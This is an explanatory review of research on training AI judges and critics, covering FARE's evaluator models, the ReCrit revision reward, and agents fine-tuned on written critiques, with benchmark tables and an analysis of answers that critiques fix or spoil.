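Early open judges such as Auto-J (2023) and Prometheus 2 (2024) learned to imitate a larger model's evaluations, and usually handled only one or two kinds of task. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a broader family of judges, called FARE, on 2.5 million examples. Its models can compare two answers, score one answer, find the wrong step in a solution, and check an answer with or without a reference.

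About 1.4 million of the examples came from existing datasets. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues made the rest by inserting errors into correct tool calls (the requests a model sends to other software) and by having 12 models answer questions with known correct answers.

FARE-8B starts from Qwen3 8B and FARE-20B from gpt-oss-20B, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. For every training example, the current model writes four evaluations. The program randomly keeps one of those with the right verdict, or drops the example if there are none. The model trains on the kept evaluations, then repeats the process on the next batch. This method is simpler than reinforcement learning and doesn't need a larger model as a teacher.

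FARE's filter also keeps worthless critiques that happen to reach the right verdict. A model that guesses between two answers has a 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, chance of being right at least once in four tries, so the filter removes very few of the pairs the model doesn't understand. FARE's test scores measure its verdicts and are weak evidence that its critiques are sound.

| Test | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 |
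|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 59.4 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 84.9 |
| RM-Bench: ignoring style | 89.9 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| VerifyBench-Hard: checking against a reference | 83.6 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 90.5 |
| ProcessBench: finding the wrong step in maths | 73.9 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| When2Call: judging tool use | 61.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 75.8 |

The training helped most with finding wrong steps and judging tool use, where FARE-20B did about as well as GPT-5. On the other three tests, FARE-20B scored higher than gpt-oss-20B but lower than gpt-oss-120B, a general model with no extra training as a judge. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the five-point gain there is uncertain.

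FARE-8B scored 80.3 on the tool-use test, higher than both FARE-20B and GPT-5, probably because the training data closely matched the test. That helps a developer who needs to judge tool calls, but FARE-8B did much worse than either model on JudgeBench, so the result doesn't show that it is a better judge in general.

Further training on a narrow task also helped. After training on only 15,000 more pairs of programs, a version called FARE-20B-Code scored about 22 points higher than gpt-oss-20B at judging the quality of test cases. The larger gpt-oss-120B scored only 32% on this task, where guessing would score 25%.

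### Answers that criticism fixes and spoils

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Critiques lead it to fix 15 of its 40 wrong answers but also to change 10 of its 60 right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, but that increase alone doesn't show that 10 answers went from right to wrong.

The net gain also depends on how good the answers were to begin with. If a is the share of right answers, f the share of wrong answers that get fixed, and s the share of right answers that get spoiled, then

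net gain = (1 − a) × f − a × s

Here f, the share of wrong answers that the critique fixes, is 15/40, or 37.5%, and s, the share of right answers that it spoils, is 10/60, or 16.7%. At the same rates, if 80 of 100 answers were right at the start, the critique would fix 7.5 and spoil 13.3, a net loss of almost 6. It breaks even when the starting accuracy a is f / (f + s), or 69%. In Xie and colleagues' results, for example, five rounds of critiques by GPT-4o raised Qwen's pass rate on the hard CodeContests problems from 7.9% to 12.5%, but lowered it on the easier MBPP+ problems from 77.8% to 74.6%.

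Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained the model that receives the criticism. It answers a science question, reads a comment, and answers again. The comments come from fixed templates that challenge the answer, ask for a check or express approval, and they contain no information about the science. The reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
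| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

Fixing a wrong answer scores 1.1 points more than leaving it alone, and spoiling a right one scores 1.6 points less. In the example above, the 15 fixes add 16.5 points and the 10 spoiled answers subtract 16, so a net gain of five right answers raises the score by only 0.5 points. To score higher, the model has to become more selective about which answers it changes.

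These are averages over three sets of questions in chemistry, biology and earth science for Qwen3.5 4B, in percentages of all questions:

| Training | Right at first | Fixed | Spoiled | Right after the comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 38.15 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 39.09 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 40.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 40.36 |
| GRPO, final answer only | 41.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 40.54 |
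| Critique-GRPO | 39.0 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 41.71 |
| ReCrit | 37.9 | 19.1 | 5.5 | 51.49 |

ReCrit's final accuracy is about ten points higher than that of the best alternative, Critique-GRPO, which also uses written critiques in training. But the model trained with ReCrit changed 5.5% of all answers from right to wrong, four times as many as the untrained model did. Its accuracy rose because it corrected far more wrong answers.

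An extra step probably explains part of this. After the second answer, a separately trained model of the same size reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final one. In tests with the 9-billion-parameter version, this step raised accuracy from 53.0% to 55.6%, but also raised the share of spoiled answers from 1.7% to 4.6%. The untrained 9B model got 45.4%, so most of the improvement came from the training itself. Rewarding only the final answer gave no improvement.

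The comments contain no evidence, so ReCrit shows that a model can learn to check its own work when someone questions it. It doesn't show how well the model would use a detailed critique or resist a persuasive but mistaken one.

### Training agents with written critiques

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used critiques to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Their agents handled airline and retail customer service or shopped in a simulated online store. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every step. For each mistake, it wrote a critique and the action the agent should have taken.

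Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models on different parts of this feedback. With two kinds of task, this gave eight settings. These are the average success rates:

| What the agent learned to write after a mistake | Average success |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.8% |
| The right action, with the mistake deleted | 51.2% |
| The right action, with the mistake left in view | 52.5% |
| The critique only | 57.4% |
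| The critique, then the right action | 59.5% |

The agents trained only on critiques never saw the correct action for a mistake, but they did better in all eight settings than those trained only on correct actions. A critique may state a rule that applies to other cases, such as "check the customer's identity before changing the booking", while a correct action covers only one case. After training, the agents didn't need to write or receive critiques.

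Much of the average gain comes from one setting, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B in the online store. The model succeeded 58.9% of the time with critiques and right actions, compared with 31.6% with right actions alone and the mistake deleted. In the other seven settings, the average gain was 5.6 points.

The reviewer also had the unusual advantage of seeing the reference actions and marking criteria. When Zeng and colleagues took these away, success in customer service fell by an average of 7.5 points for the three smaller agents. The smallest, Gemma 4 E2B, dropped from 46.6% to 34.2%, slightly below the 35.9% it reached when trained on right actions from the fully informed reviewer. Replacing the reviewer's detailed instructions with a short prompt usually mattered less.

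Gemma 4 31B also improved by learning from its own critiques, from 65.1% to 69.4% in customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% in the store. It had the reference actions when it wrote the critiques, so this doesn't show that a model can improve by criticising itself without outside information.

### When a trained critic is worth having

For general judging, a strong general open model is the better starting point. gpt-oss-120B beat FARE-20B on most tests without any training as a judge. Wang, Wang and colleagues' 7B reward model scored 63.4%, below an ordinary 32B model from the same family (66.7%). Training did help at the larger size, where their 32B version scored 73.0%, above DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general open model (70.5%).

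General models also improve quickly. Qwen 3.6 27B, released after FARE, got about nine in ten JudgeBench pairs right in Cao and colleagues' study, though that figure isn't directly comparable with FARE's. A developer who trains a critic can expect to compare it with a new general model within months.

A trained critic makes most sense for a narrow task that the developer can check automatically and that general models do badly. Examples include competition programming, tool calls and the quality of test cases. Training can also use information that the critic won't have when it is in use, such as test results or reference actions. If the critic reviews millions of answers, a small specialised model may save enough money to justify training it.

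Training a critic still requires a capable enough starting model. Before training CTRL, Xie and colleagues gave untrained critics the test results and measured how their critiques changed a programming model's pass rate. A 7B critic lowered a 7B model's pass rate by a third, while a 32B critic raised a 32B model's pass rate by half.

The case for training critics is weaker for open-ended writing. Rewarding critiques of such writing has improved verdicts by only a few points, and the evidence that the critiques themselves improved comes mostly from other language models' judgments. A developer would need to have people compare the trained critic's critiques with those from the best general model the developer can afford. The developer would also need to count how many answers get better and how many get worse when the same reviser uses each critic's feedback.
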